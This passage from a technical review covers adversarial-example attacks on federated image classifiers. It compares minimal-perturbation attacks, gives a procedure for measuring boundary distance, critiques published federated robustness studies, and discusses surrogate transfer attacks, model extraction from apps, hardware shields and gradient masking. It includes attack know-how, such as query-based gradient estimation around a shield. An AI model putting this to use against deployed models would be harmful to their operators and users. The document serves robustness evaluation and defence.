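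On one CIFAR-10 network, the average L2 perturbation was 0.17 for the easiest wrong class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. A single quick attack can therefore overestimate the perturbation needed by several times.

### Attacks that adjust the radius: DDN, FMN and FAB

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), the attack that Rony and colleagues propose, does without the constant. It adjusts the direction of the perturbation by gradient steps and its length by a simple rule. In each iteration the attack takes a step of fixed length in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss. It then sets the L2 norm of the perturbation to

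$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if the current point is adversarial,}\\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attack rescales the perturbation onto a sphere around the original sample, and the sphere shrinks after each success and grows after each failure. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and a radius of 1, a success reduces the radius to 0.95 and a failure then raises it to 0.9975. Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate, so the radius is multiplied by $1-\gamma^2$ every two steps. Clipping keeps the pixels valid, and the attack returns the smallest adversarial perturbation it found.

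The starting radius is 1, so $\gamma$ and the number of iterations limit which distances the attack can reach. With 100 iterations and $\gamma = 0.05$, the radius can fall to about 0.006 or rise to about 130. With $\gamma = 0.01$, it cannot fall below about 0.37, so the attack would overestimate the distance for any more fragile sample. If many estimates are bunched at the lowest reachable radius, the settings may be the cause.

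The rescaling works for L2, but it hampers the search in other norms, according to *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021). The paper's Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) handles L2, L-infinity, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L0 (the number of changed values). It allows the perturbation to be any length up to the current radius.

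The first part updates the radius. As long as the attack has found no adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary with the same linear approximation as DeepFool:

$$\varepsilon_k = \|\delta_{k-1}\|_p + \frac{L(x_{k-1})}{\|\nabla L(x_{k-1})\|_q}.$$

Here $L$ is the logit gap to the closest other class, $p$ is the norm used to measure the perturbation, and $q$ is the matching norm for the gradient (2 for L2, 1 for L-infinity). After a success, FMN multiplies the radius by $1-\gamma_k$ and caps it at the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. If a later point returns to the original class, FMN multiplies the radius by $1+\gamma_k$. The factor $\gamma_k$ shrinks during the run, which dampens the oscillation around the boundary.

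In the second part, FMN takes a gradient step that reduces the logit gap, projects the perturbation back inside the radius, and clips the pixels. The projection shortens the perturbation if it is too long under L2, or caps each coordinate's change under L-infinity. The perturbed sample then moves along the boundary towards a local minimum, where no small step along the boundary brings it closer to the original sample.

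The worked example shows how such a search can end at the wrong boundary. FMN's loss uses only the rival class with the highest logit, which at the start is B. The first radius is therefore 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and the first step moves towards B. If the directions towards A and B are perpendicular, this step does not reduce the gap to A, and the attack may settle at 0.8 without finding the boundary at 0.5. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack uses the same kind of gap and has the same risk. Attacking each class separately avoids this risk but multiplies the computation by the number of rival classes.

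Starting from a different point can also help. FMN can begin from a sample of another class. It then runs a ten-step binary search along the line between the two samples to find a point near the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings automatically, begins without a limit on the radius so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) is one of a family of attacks that move along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original sample. It supports the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Pintor and colleagues report that such attacks converge in relatively few steps, but that each step requires solving a fairly compute-intensive optimisation problem. A variant of FAB runs the attack once for each candidate class and keeps the best result, which guards against the error in the example.

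Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with these attacks on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 models, most of them trained for robustness, using 1,000 test images per dataset. They tuned every attack in two ways, once with the same settings for all samples and once with the best of 10 to 16 runs for each sample. FMN generally found smaller perturbations than the other attacks in L0, L1 and L-infinity and did about as well as the best of them in L2.

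### Bisection with a fixed-budget attack

Many software libraries and published evaluations use projected gradient descent (PGD), which looks for any success within a fixed budget $\varepsilon$. In the L-infinity norm, each step is

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_i + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x_i, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ cuts every coordinate's total change back to at most $\varepsilon$. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues describe the usual version, which starts from a random point within the budget.

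Each PGD run shows whether the attack succeeds at one budget, and bisection turns a series of runs into an estimate of distance. Suppose PGD changes the prediction at a budget of 0.08. It then succeeds at 0.04, fails at 0.02, succeeds at 0.03 and fails at 0.025. The estimate is now 0.03, the smallest budget that worked, which is 0.005 above the largest that failed. Each further run halves that gap, so it falls below 0.0001 by the tenth run after the initial one. Carlini and Wagner used a search of this kind to compare FGSM and its iterative version with their own attack, keeping the smallest budget that worked for each image.

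Only the successes are firm evidence. If PGD fails at 0.025, it may have missed a perturbation of 0.024. PGD can also fail at a larger budget and succeed at a smaller one, although any perturbation within the smaller budget is also within the larger. Bisection assumes this does not happen. Using several random starts at each budget makes it less likely, and trying a few budgets below a failure can reveal it.

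### Cost in gradient evaluations

A gradient evaluation is one backward pass through the network, which gives the gradient of a single number, such as a logit or the loss. These evaluations take up most of the computing time in these attacks. The table shows the number of evaluations for one sample in a ten-class problem, with one start and no repeats. The Carlini-Wagner setting is the original one and covers a single target class. The DDN and FMN settings follow their developers' experiments, and the PGD setting is illustrative.

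| Attack | Gradients per iteration | Setting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | One per class | 3 iterations | 30 |
| DDN | One | 100 iterations | 100 |
| PGD with bisection | One | 10 budgets, 40 steps each | 400 |
| FMN | One | 1,000 iterations | 1,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | One | 20 constants, 10,000 steps each | 200,000 |

The table leaves out FAB because a gradient count would not include the optimisation problem FAB solves in each step. The number of gradients DeepFool needs grows with the number of classes, and a problem with 1,000 classes would take 3,000 gradients unless the attack considers only the classes with the highest logits. Carlini and Wagner's 10,000 steps are more than the attack usually needs, since in 92% of cases their optimiser came within 5% of the best result after 1,000 steps.

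Running times show a similar gap. Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. DDN took under ten minutes, or about half a second per image, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours, or about two minutes per image. DDN also found smaller perturbations on this dataset.

A client with 500 samples that makes five local passes computes 2,500 sample gradients per round of training. Measuring all its samples with DDN takes 50,000 gradients, as much work as 20 rounds. The full Carlini-Wagner search would take as much work as 40,000 rounds. A hospital can easily run DDN on all its samples, and a phone could spread the work over several nights. The Carlini-Wagner search makes more sense for a few samples on which the faster attacks disagree.

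### A measurement procedure

The estimates are comparable between clients only if everyone measures in the same way. These steps cover the choices that change the result.

1. Fix the model. Save the parameters from one stated round, normally the final one, and record a checksum so that clients can confirm they measured the same model. Switch off dropout and other randomness that belongs only to training. In personalised federated learning, use the model that will actually classify the sample.
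2. Fix the samples before running any attack. Take them from data that the client held back from training, and record the client, the true label and the predicted label for each.
3. Fix the norm and the units. Many networks divide pixel values by their standard deviation before the first layer. If that is 0.25, a distance of 0.5 on the original scale becomes 2.0 on the rescaled one. Clients that each use their own standard deviation would get incomparable figures, so measure on the original scale.
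4. Run several attacks of different kinds, for example DeepFool, DDN or FMN, and PGD with bisection, and give every attack the same definition of success. DeepFool looks for a change of prediction, while the standard forms of DDN and FMN look for a wrong answer and return zero for a sample that the model already misclassifies. Giving them the predicted class in place of the true label removes the difference.
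5. Check every result. Clip the altered sample to the valid range, round it if the application stores whole numbers, run it through the model again, and recompute the norm of the change.
6. Keep the smallest success for each sample and note which attack found it.
7. Record a failure as a failure, along with the largest perturbation the attack tried.
8. Report the distribution of the estimates for each client and each class.

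In symbols, if attack $a$ returns the perturbation $\delta_a$, the estimate is

$$\hat{r}(x) = \min_a \big\{\|\delta_a\| : x + \delta_a \in \mathcal{X},\ \hat{y}(x+\delta_a) \neq \hat{y}(x)\big\} \ \geq\ r(x).$$

Adding another attack can lower this value but never raise it, so including a weak one does no harm beyond the time it takes. A perturbation found with a surrogate can also be included if it works on the shared model.

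Rounding a perturbed image to whole brightness steps can undo an attack on a fragile sample. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.17, which changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.003 if spread evenly. That is less than one brightness step in a stored image, which is 1/255, or about 0.004. When rounding undid an attack, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

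The next table shows steps 6 and 7 for three invented samples, with L2 distances and a largest tried perturbation of 3.

| Sample | DeepFool | DDN | PGD with bisection | Recorded estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.90 | Failed | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed | None up to 3 |

Leaving sample 3 out would give a mean of about 0.92 and make the model look more fragile than the full set of attack results indicates. Similarly, Carlini and Wagner report a mean perturbation of 0.26 for FGSM on MNIST, but that mean covers only the 42% of images for which the attack reached an average-difficulty target class. Failures affect the median less. If sample 3 is counted as larger than the other two, the median is 1.35 whatever sample 3's true value. But a failure may also mean that the attack's search went wrong, so a high failure rate for one client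 or class is a reason to try other attacks before calling those samples robust.

For step 8, a client can report its median and lowest tenth alongside the full list. The breakdown by class can show whether the most fragile samples belong to a class that few other clients hold. Results from small clients need more caution, since the lowest tenth of 20 samples is only two.

### Federated studies that used these attacks

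Chang et al. and Dang, Hapuarachchi et al. ran minimal-perturbation attacks on federated models, but both groups published only accuracy under attack. Neither reported perturbation sizes for individual samples or a breakdown by client.

Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise seven emotions from 9,365 recordings of Italian speech by 68 speakers. The network received each recording as a spectrogram, an image of how the energy at different pitches changes over time. After 300 rounds of ordinary federated training, the researchers attacked the test recordings with FGSM and PGD at an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and with DeepFool in L2. They scored the model by unweighted average recall, which is the share of each emotion's recordings classified correctly, averaged over the seven emotions.

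Recall was 94.1% without an attack, 20.8% under FGSM, 10.0% under PGD and 3.0% under DeepFool. Chang and colleagues then trained three more models, each on adversarial examples from one attack. Recall under attack rose to 89.7% for FGSM and 87.3% for PGD but fell to 2.0% for DeepFool. They conclude that adversarial training does not protect against DeepFool, and suggest its perturbations fit the specific model too closely.

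The figures do not establish this conclusion. FGSM and PGD limited the size of the perturbation and could fail, but DeepFool had no such limit and ran until the prediction changed or it had made five iterations. It will fool almost any model, whether the samples lie 0.1 or 10 from the decision boundary, so adversarial training may have doubled these distances and still left recall near zero. Only the norms of the perturbations could show whether it did, and DeepFool had already produced a perturbation for every test recording. The test set included recordings from each speaker, so Chang and colleagues could also have compared the distances across speakers.

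They also tested a defence that randomly resizes and pads the spectrogram before classification. It raised the ordinary model's recall on the DeepFool examples from 3.0% to 71.3%. A DeepFool perturbation pushes the input just past the decision boundary, so even a slight change can move the input back across. The recordings are still not robust, because an attacker who knows about the resizing can look for a somewhat larger perturbation that still works after it. Rony and colleagues list randomisation among the defences that later attacks defeated.

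Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues studied CIFAR-10 with five and ten clients, all of which took part in every round. The clients trained on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255 and on images with added random noise. The team then attacked the global model with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID, 5 clients | 80.8% | 81% | 79% | 71% |
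| IID, 10 clients | 66.2% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| One class per client | 11.0% | 11% | 12% | 11% |

With ten clients, the model's accuracy was about ten points higher under three of the attacks than with no attack. This is impossible under the usual definition of robust accuracy, which counts a sample only if the model classifies both the original and the attacked version correctly. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack also have no built-in limit on perturbation size, so against a fixed model they should bring accuracy close to zero, as DeepFool did for the speech model.

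The likely cause is the random noise that Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues added to the test images before scoring. They write that noise probably distorts the carefully calculated perturbations. Their noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which gives an L2 norm of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image. That is more than 30 times the average perturbation that Carlini and Wagner needed on their undefended network. DeepFool may also have corrected some predictions, because changing the prediction for an image that the model already misclassifies can make it right.

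These problems also affect the comparison between IID and non-IID data. When each of the ten clients held two classes, accuracy without an attack fell from 66.2% to 57.8%, and accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 76% to 57%. The second drop is larger, which could equally mean that samples moved closer to the boundary or that the model trained on uneven data is more sensitive to noise. Measuring the distances on both models, without noise and on images that both classify correctly, would separate the two explanations.

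## The case for assuming that the insider lacks the model

A client's device needs the global model to train it, but the device's owner may have no practical way to read the parameters. Li, Gao and Wang (2023) make this case in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* with the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word. Users join the training by installing an app that encapsulates the local computation and encrypts its messages. An attacker would have to hack the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic to obtain the global model.

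Li and colleagues think a simpler attack is more realistic. The client behaves well throughout training and later trains a surrogate on its own data. It then makes adversarial examples on the surrogate and tries them on the federated model. Aggregation rules that discard suspicious updates cannot stop this client, because its updates are honest. The attack also seems to benefit from using data that helped to train the federated model, since surrogates trained on other data from the same distribution, or on a related image collection, worked less well.

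White-box accuracy also hardly helps an operator compare two networks that had no adversarial training, because most such networks score close to zero. One federated CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 90.3% on unaltered images and 0.05% under white-box PGD at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Attacks with surrogates succeeded between about 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how the attacker trained the surrogate. If real attackers lack the parameters, the operator needs to know about this variation.

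### Whether a client can extract the model

Gboard is a counterexample. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) report that they extracted the app's next-word model, a recurrent network with a dictionary of 9,502 words, and used its parameters as the global model in their experiments. Google's later paper, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), describes secure aggregation and differential privacy, but neither hides the model from the phone. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on images, and Gboard is an odd example for evasion attacks measured with norms, because typed words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.01.

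Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, note that someone with physical or privileged software access to a device can copy a complete model from its storage. They think federated learning makes this much harder, because the model is split among many participants and protected by aggregation protocols. But in their own background section, the server sends the global model back to all the nodes, so only the data are split.

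Extracting the model can greatly change the measured robustness. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 244 models from Android apps and converted 92.6% of them from a format that does not support gradient computation into one that does. Their attacks succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for earlier attacks through surrogates, and used perturbations a hundred times smaller. These were not specifically federated models, but the same gap could arise wherever a defender tests only with surrogates.

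Li and colleagues' assumption that the insider lacks the model probably holds for most phone owners. But every client receives the same global model, so a single client who extracts it can pass it on to the others. The assumption is more plausible when the model changes often, since an extracted copy soon becomes outdated. It is least plausible in cross-silo learning, where a hospital or bank may run the training software on its own machines.

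### Surrogates trained on a few clients' data

Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet200, a larger and more realistic image collection. They divided the training images equally and at random among 100 clients, 10% of whom took part in each round, and trained both the small convolutional network of McMahan and colleagues and the much deeper ResNet-50. The standard attack was PGD with ten steps and no random restarts, at L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet200.

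They measured success by the transfer rate. Let $f'$ be the surrogate, $f$ the target and $x'$ the altered version of $x$ made on the surrogate. Then

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{\#\{x : f'(x)=y,\ f'(x')\neq y,\ f(x)=y,\ f(x')\neq y\}}{\#\{x : f'(x)=y,\ f'(x')\neq y,\ f(x)=y\}}.$$

The transfer rate is calculated only on images that both models classify correctly before the attack and that fool the surrogate after it. It is the share of these images that also fool the target. If 480 of 1,000 test images qualify and 384 of them fool the target, the transfer rate is 80%, although those 384 images are only 38% of the test set. A poor surrogate can therefore have a high transfer rate on a small set of images.

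The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. A client's share is 500 images.

| Clients whose data the attacker holds | Surrogate training and attack | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Standard training, PGD | About 3% |
| 1 | Augmentation and pretraining, PGD | 36% |
| 2 | Augmentation and pretraining, PGD | 48% |
| 5 | Augmentation and pretraining, PGD | 70% |
| 7 | Augmentation and pretraining, PGD | 80% |
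| 3 | AutoAttack instead of PGD | Over 80% |
| 10 | AutoAttack instead of PGD | 85% |
| 20 | Standard training, PGD | 90% |
| 100 | Standard training, PGD | 71.9% |

Augmentation means training on varied copies of the images. Pretraining means starting from parameters already trained on ImageNet, so these surrogates used far more data than the clients' own images. AutoAttack is a set of strong attacks that need no manual tuning.

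The abstract gives a highest attack rate of over 80% with 3% of the clients' data. This matches the AutoAttack result for three clients, but it is not the highest rate in the experiments. The introduction mentions 81% and 85% with AutoAttack right after the PGD results for 5% and 7% of users, which suggests that they are for the same shares. The results section gives the 85% for 10% of users, so the 81% may well be the result for three clients. Either way, a few clients' data were enough for most of the counted examples to transfer.

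The transfer rate fell when the attacker had all the data. Li and colleagues suggest that more data help at first by making the surrogate more accurate, after which the main remaining difference is that the attacker trained the surrogate centrally while the target was trained by federated learning. When they divided the attacker's data among simulated clients and trained the surrogate by federated learning too, the transfer rate rose to as much as 99%. The attacker did not need to know how the real data were divided, since surrogates trained on a different random division did about as well.

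The small network was harder to attack. The transfer rate was 50% with 20% of the clients' data and 56.6% with all of it. On ImageNet200, a centrally trained ResNet-50 reached 54.0% with all the data, and when data was limited, the rate again tended to rise with the number of clients.

A single client had more power in smaller federations. With ten clients, one attacker's data gave a transfer rate of over 60% and two attackers' data gave 90%. With 30 clients, three attackers reached over 70% and five reached 90%. Ten clients is typical for cross-silo learning, where an attacker is also most likely to have the model itself.

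### Heterogeneity and averaging

Li and colleagues then varied the federation and attacked it with a surrogate model trained centrally on all the data. They summarised the trends with Spearman's coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises.

| Change to the federation | ResNet-50 | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| More classes allowed per client, 10 clients | 0.80 | 0.45 |
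| More classes allowed per client, 100 clients | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| More even class proportions (Dirichlet method) | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| More clients sharing the same data | −0.63 | −0.83 |
| More clients averaged per round | −0.79 | −0.83 |

Transfer was generally weaker when clients held fewer classes, when more clients shared the data, and when the server averaged more of them per round. In the Dirichlet method, which draws each client's class proportions at random, the setting that controls how uneven they are had no significant effect on the small network. The averaging result also held for a surrogate trained on only 30% of the clients' data, with coefficients of −0.71 and −0.77.

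A transfer rate can be lower because the samples lie farther from the target's decision boundary or because the surrogate's perturbations point in a less effective direction. Only the greater distance makes the samples safer against an attacker who has the target's parameters. An attacker may be able to correct the direction by training a better surrogate, as the results with federated surrogates suggest.

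The theory in the paper concerns direction. For an L2 perturbation small enough to treat the loss as linear, Li and colleagues compare the increase in the target's loss when the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient with the increase when it follows the target's own. The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

$$R = \frac{\nabla_x \ell'(x)\cdot\nabla_x \ell(x)}{\|\nabla_x \ell'(x)\|_2\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_2}.$$

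Here $\ell'$ is the surrogate's loss and $\ell$ the target's. They derive a lower bound on the expected value of $R$ and show that this bound falls as the clients' data become more heterogeneous. The result is consistent with the experiments but does not prove that heterogeneity weakens transfer, because $R$ can stay high while its lower bound falls. The proof also assumes a much simpler model than a neural network.

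### Attacks between clients with different models

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower assumption, that the attacker is a current or former client that has its own local model but not the victim's. The system uses FedProx, a variant of federated averaging in which each client adds $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$ to its training loss to keep its local parameters $w$ close to the global parameters $w_t$.

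Xiong and colleagues call an adversarial example more transferable when the attacker's and victim's models have a more similar loss on it. Their theorem limits the difference between these losses. The proof first bounds it by the distance between the two models' parameters. Both clients start the round from the same global model, so this distance is zero at first. It grows with each local step because clients with different class proportions follow different gradients. After $m$ steps, the derivation supports the bound

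$$|\ell_A-\ell_V| \leq \iota\,\eta \left(\sum_c |p_V(c)-p_A(c)|\right)\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} b^j G_j, \qquad b = 1-\eta\mu+\eta\gamma.$$

Here $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in the attacker's and victim's data, and $\eta$ is the step size. The constants $\iota$ and $\gamma$ limit how fast the loss and its gradient change with the parameters, and $G_j$ is the largest gradient on the attacker's model $j+1$ steps before the end.

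The published theorem differs from the derivation in two places. It adds the last sum instead of multiplying by it, and it leaves out the absolute values around the class differences. Without absolute values, the differences sum to zero for any two clients. For example, if the attacker has half cats and half dogs, and the victim half dogs and half ships, the differences are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, whose absolute values sum to 1. The experiments use the sum of absolute values.

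The corrected bound guarantees similar losses when class proportions are similar and the other terms are small, but it still does not guarantee that an attack will fail when the proportions differ. The bound can also be very loose. If $b$ is 1.1, the earliest of 100 local steps has a weight of about 12,500.

The proof also shows that this attacker starts every round from the current global model, which the attacker in Li and colleagues' experiments never sees. Xiong and colleagues call the setting black-box in one place and grey-box in another, and grey-box is the better description.

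They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients, 400 rounds and two networks, VGG11 and WideResNet. In each round, either 80% or all of the clients took part. For the non-IID data, they drew class proportions from Dirichlet distributions at three levels of unevenness. The attacks were four iterative versions of FGSM with 100 steps and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

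Attack success fell sharply as the distance between the two models' parameters grew. The difference in loss grew with the difference in class proportions, with Spearman coefficients above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. These moderate correlations fit the theorem, but other causes may also contribute.

Their defence has two parts. The first splits each image into components by singular value decomposition and learns a mask that weakens the components most useful to an attacker. The second is adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and altered images. The table compares the full defence with federated adversarial training (FAT) without the mask, and the ranges cover the four attacks.

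| Data | Network | Accuracy without attack or defence | Under attack, FAT | Under attack, mask and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | VGG11 | 94.5% | 78.0–84.2% | 79.9–85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | WideResNet | 88.7% | 78.2–80.9% | 82.5–83.9% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | VGG11 | 87.0% | 45.1–49.0% | 49.9–53.6% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | WideResNet | 75.6% | 45.7–47.5% | 54.1–56.8% |
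| SVHN, IID | VGG11 | 97.8% | 42.9–54.1% | 45.6–61.6% |
| SVHN, IID | WideResNet | 96.5% | 54.9–60.4% | 56.5–64.0% |
| SVHN, non-IID | VGG11 | 95.3% | 27.4–32.9% | 28.5–36.3% |
| SVHN, non-IID | WideResNet | 92.5% | 23.2–25.7% | 25.0–28.8% |

The mask improved accuracy under every attack, by about 1 to 9 percentage points. Without any defence, accuracy under attack was below 1% in all eight cases. Xiong and colleagues write that attacks on these undefended models tend to be slightly less effective with non-IID data, but the results cannot show this because the attacks succeeded almost completely with both IID and non-IID data. Recording the smallest successful perturbation for each sample would show whether non-IID data made any difference.

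With either defence, accuracy under attack was much lower for non-IID data. Adversarial training may work less well on such data, so this result does not contradict the theorem.

### Hiding part of the model in hardware

Encapsulation in an app is a software barrier. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the device's owner cannot normally read, could give the view of Li and colleagues firmer support, but such environments are not yet common. Of the 14 platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, only Huawei's MindSpore lists them. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, about half of the published defences for on-device models address model theft, and none of those they reviewed addresses adversarial attacks.

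*Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) proposes a shield called PELTA for federated clients. The protected area on typical phones may hold as little as 30 MB, while large image models can exceed 500 MB, so PELTA protects only the first few layers, hiding their weights, their intermediate values and the derivatives that link them to the input.

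The client can still use the model to classify images. It can also compute gradients backwards from the output as far as the first unprotected layer. By the chain rule, the gradient an evasion attack needs is

$$\nabla_x \ell = J^{\top}\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient at that layer and $J$ describes how the layer's input changes with the image. The client can compute $\delta$ but not $J$, so it does not know how to change the pixels.

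Queyrut and colleagues tested this on 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset. Their attacker replaced the missing step with a random, untrained operation that enlarges $\delta$ to the size of the image. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Network | PGD, no shield | PGD, shield | APGD, no shield | APGD, shield |
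|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

For the transformer, the shield covered 1.34% of the model and needed about 15 MB. It worked less well for the other two models, possibly because the gradient at their first visible layer still resembles the image's layout. Queyrut and colleagues simulated the shield by withholding the hidden values from the attacker, so they did not test whether someone could break into the hardware.

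The shield does not change the model's predictions, so it does not change the samples' distances to the decision boundary. It only makes those distances harder for the client to measure. The client could train a replacement for the shielded layers, or take their parameters from a public model if the federation started from one. Queyrut and colleagues leave both possibilities to future work and state that PELTA does not protect against black-box attacks.

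A patient client could also estimate the missing gradient from the model's outputs. It would slightly change each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, one at a time, and record the effect on the output, which takes 3,073 runs of the model. An attack with 100 iterations would need about 307,000 runs, or about 51 minutes per image at 10 milliseconds per run. The client would do all of this on its own device, where the server cannot count the queries.

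### Distance along a surrogate's direction

If the attacker has only a surrogate model, the useful measurement for a sample is how far the attacker must move it in the direction computed from the surrogate before the target model's prediction changes.

1. Train a surrogate on the data the attacker is assumed to hold, and record the number of clients, the architecture and any pretraining.
2. Run a minimal-perturbation attack such as DDN on the surrogate. Divide the perturbation by its L2 norm to get a direction $u$ of length one.
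3. Move the sample along $u$ in small steps until the target's prediction changes, then narrow down the crossing by bisection. Stop if the sample leaves the valid range.
4. Repeat with several surrogates and keep the smallest distance, since a real attacker may have trained a better one.

The third step needs the target's predictions but not its parameters. A defender can run it on its own copy of the target, and an attacker can run it by querying the target. An attacker who can't query the target has to guess how far to go.

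When the decision boundary is flat near the sample, this distance depends on only two numbers. Let $d$ be the L2 boundary distance and $\theta$ the angle between $u$ and the shortest path to the boundary. Moving a distance $t$ along $u$ brings the sample only $t\cos\theta$ closer to the boundary, so the prediction changes at

$$t = \frac{d}{\cos\theta}.$$

A true distance of 0.5 is therefore measured as about 0.7 at 44 degrees, 1.0 at 60 degrees and 2.9 at 80 degrees. If the boundary curves, the formula is no longer exact, but the measured distance still cannot be smaller than the true distance.

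The linear example from the first section gives almost the same angle. The global model has weights (3, 4). Suppose client B cannot read them and uses its own model, with weights (6, 1), as a surrogate. The angle between the two weight vectors is about 44 degrees. The sample (1, 1) lies 0.4 from the global model's boundary, but along B's direction the global model's predicted label changes at a distance of 0.55. The label from B's own model changes at 0.82. The inter-boundary distance is the difference, 0.27.

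For L-infinity distances, the error depends on the signs of the surrogate's gradient instead of the angle. The attacker changes every input value by the same amount, up or down according to those signs. If the signs are correct for values that carry a share $a$ of the target's total absolute gradient, and the boundary is flat, the measured distance is $d/(2a-1)$, provided $a$ is above one half. If $a$ is 0.85, a true distance of 0.5 is measured as about 0.71. In the linear example, all the weights are positive, so B's surrogate gives the exact L-infinity distance despite its error in L2.

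These readings apply to an attacker with a particular surrogate and overstate safety against one who has the parameters. At a budget of 0.6, a sample with a reading of 0.7 looks safe, but a white-box attacker can flip it at 0.5. The readings can also rank samples in the wrong order. At 20 degrees, a sample with a true distance of 0.6 has a reading of 0.64, so it looks more fragile than the first sample although it is more robust. To find out which samples would be most exposed if a client extracted the model, a defender has to measure on the model itself.

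## How close attack estimates come to the true distance

An attack that finds a perturbation of size 0.5 may have missed one of size 0.1. Claiming that a sample is safe up to some distance requires proof that no smaller perturbation works. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, calls this a key problem in research on adversarial examples, because attacks give an upper bound on the distance while security guarantees require a lower bound.

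On this view, a defender should rely on proven bounds. The argument is especially strong in federated learning, where a client can keep its copy of the global model and try a better attack years later. A proven bound for that copy would still hold, but an attack estimate reflects only the attacks available when the defender made it.

### Why attacks overestimate the distance

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients do not help an attack find adversarial examples that exist. It can happen with the linear global model from the first section, which has weights (3, 4) and constant −5. Multiplying all three numbers by 100 leaves the decision boundary in place, so the sample (1, 1) still lies at a distance of 0.4 from it. But the sample's score rises from 2 to 200, and the model's probability for the positive class then differs from 1 by about $10^{-87}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient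 of the cross-entropy loss becomes exactly zero, and an attack that follows this gradient never leaves its starting point. DeepFool, which uses the logits, still computes the correct distance, 200/500 = 0.4.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) lists three typical masking techniques. A defender can add a layer without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression or rounding to fewer brightness levels. The defender can also make the gradient vanish numerically, as in the linear example, or distort the loss in a small region around each data point. Many of these techniques have failed as defences because the adversarial examples still existed and a different attack could find them.

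Masking can also arise by accident. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites work showing that adversarial training with a single-step attack can produce a network whose loss is poorly approximated by a linear function. FGSM relies on that approximation, so this could explain part of the 89.7% recall that Chang and colleagues reported for their FGSM-trained speech model under FGSM attack.

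Even with informative gradients, a search can settle in a local minimum. In the earlier example, it could find the boundary with class B at 0.8 and miss the closer boundary with class A at 0.5. A search that stops too early returns a perturbation it could still have shortened, and programming errors have the same effect.

Several checks can reveal an overestimate:

- Remove the limit on perturbation size. As long as the model assigns some valid input to another class, a successful perturbation exists for every sample, so any failure is the attack's fault.
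- Double the number of steps. If the estimates keep falling, the search had not finished.
- Try perturbations that do not depend on the model's own gradients, such as random noise or examples made on a surrogate. A client already holds suitable surrogates in the earlier global models it has kept. If one of these perturbations is smaller than the white-box result, the white-box attack missed it.
- Search the line between the original and the altered sample for an earlier crossing.
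- Count the samples whose input gradient is zero or nearly zero.

Passing all these checks does not prove that an estimate is tight, because every attack may have missed the same perturbation. The usual next step is to design a stronger attack for the suspect network, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* describes as time-consuming and often not obvious. The paper proposes measuring the degree of masking instead of treating it as either present or absent.

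### Comparing attacks on equal terms

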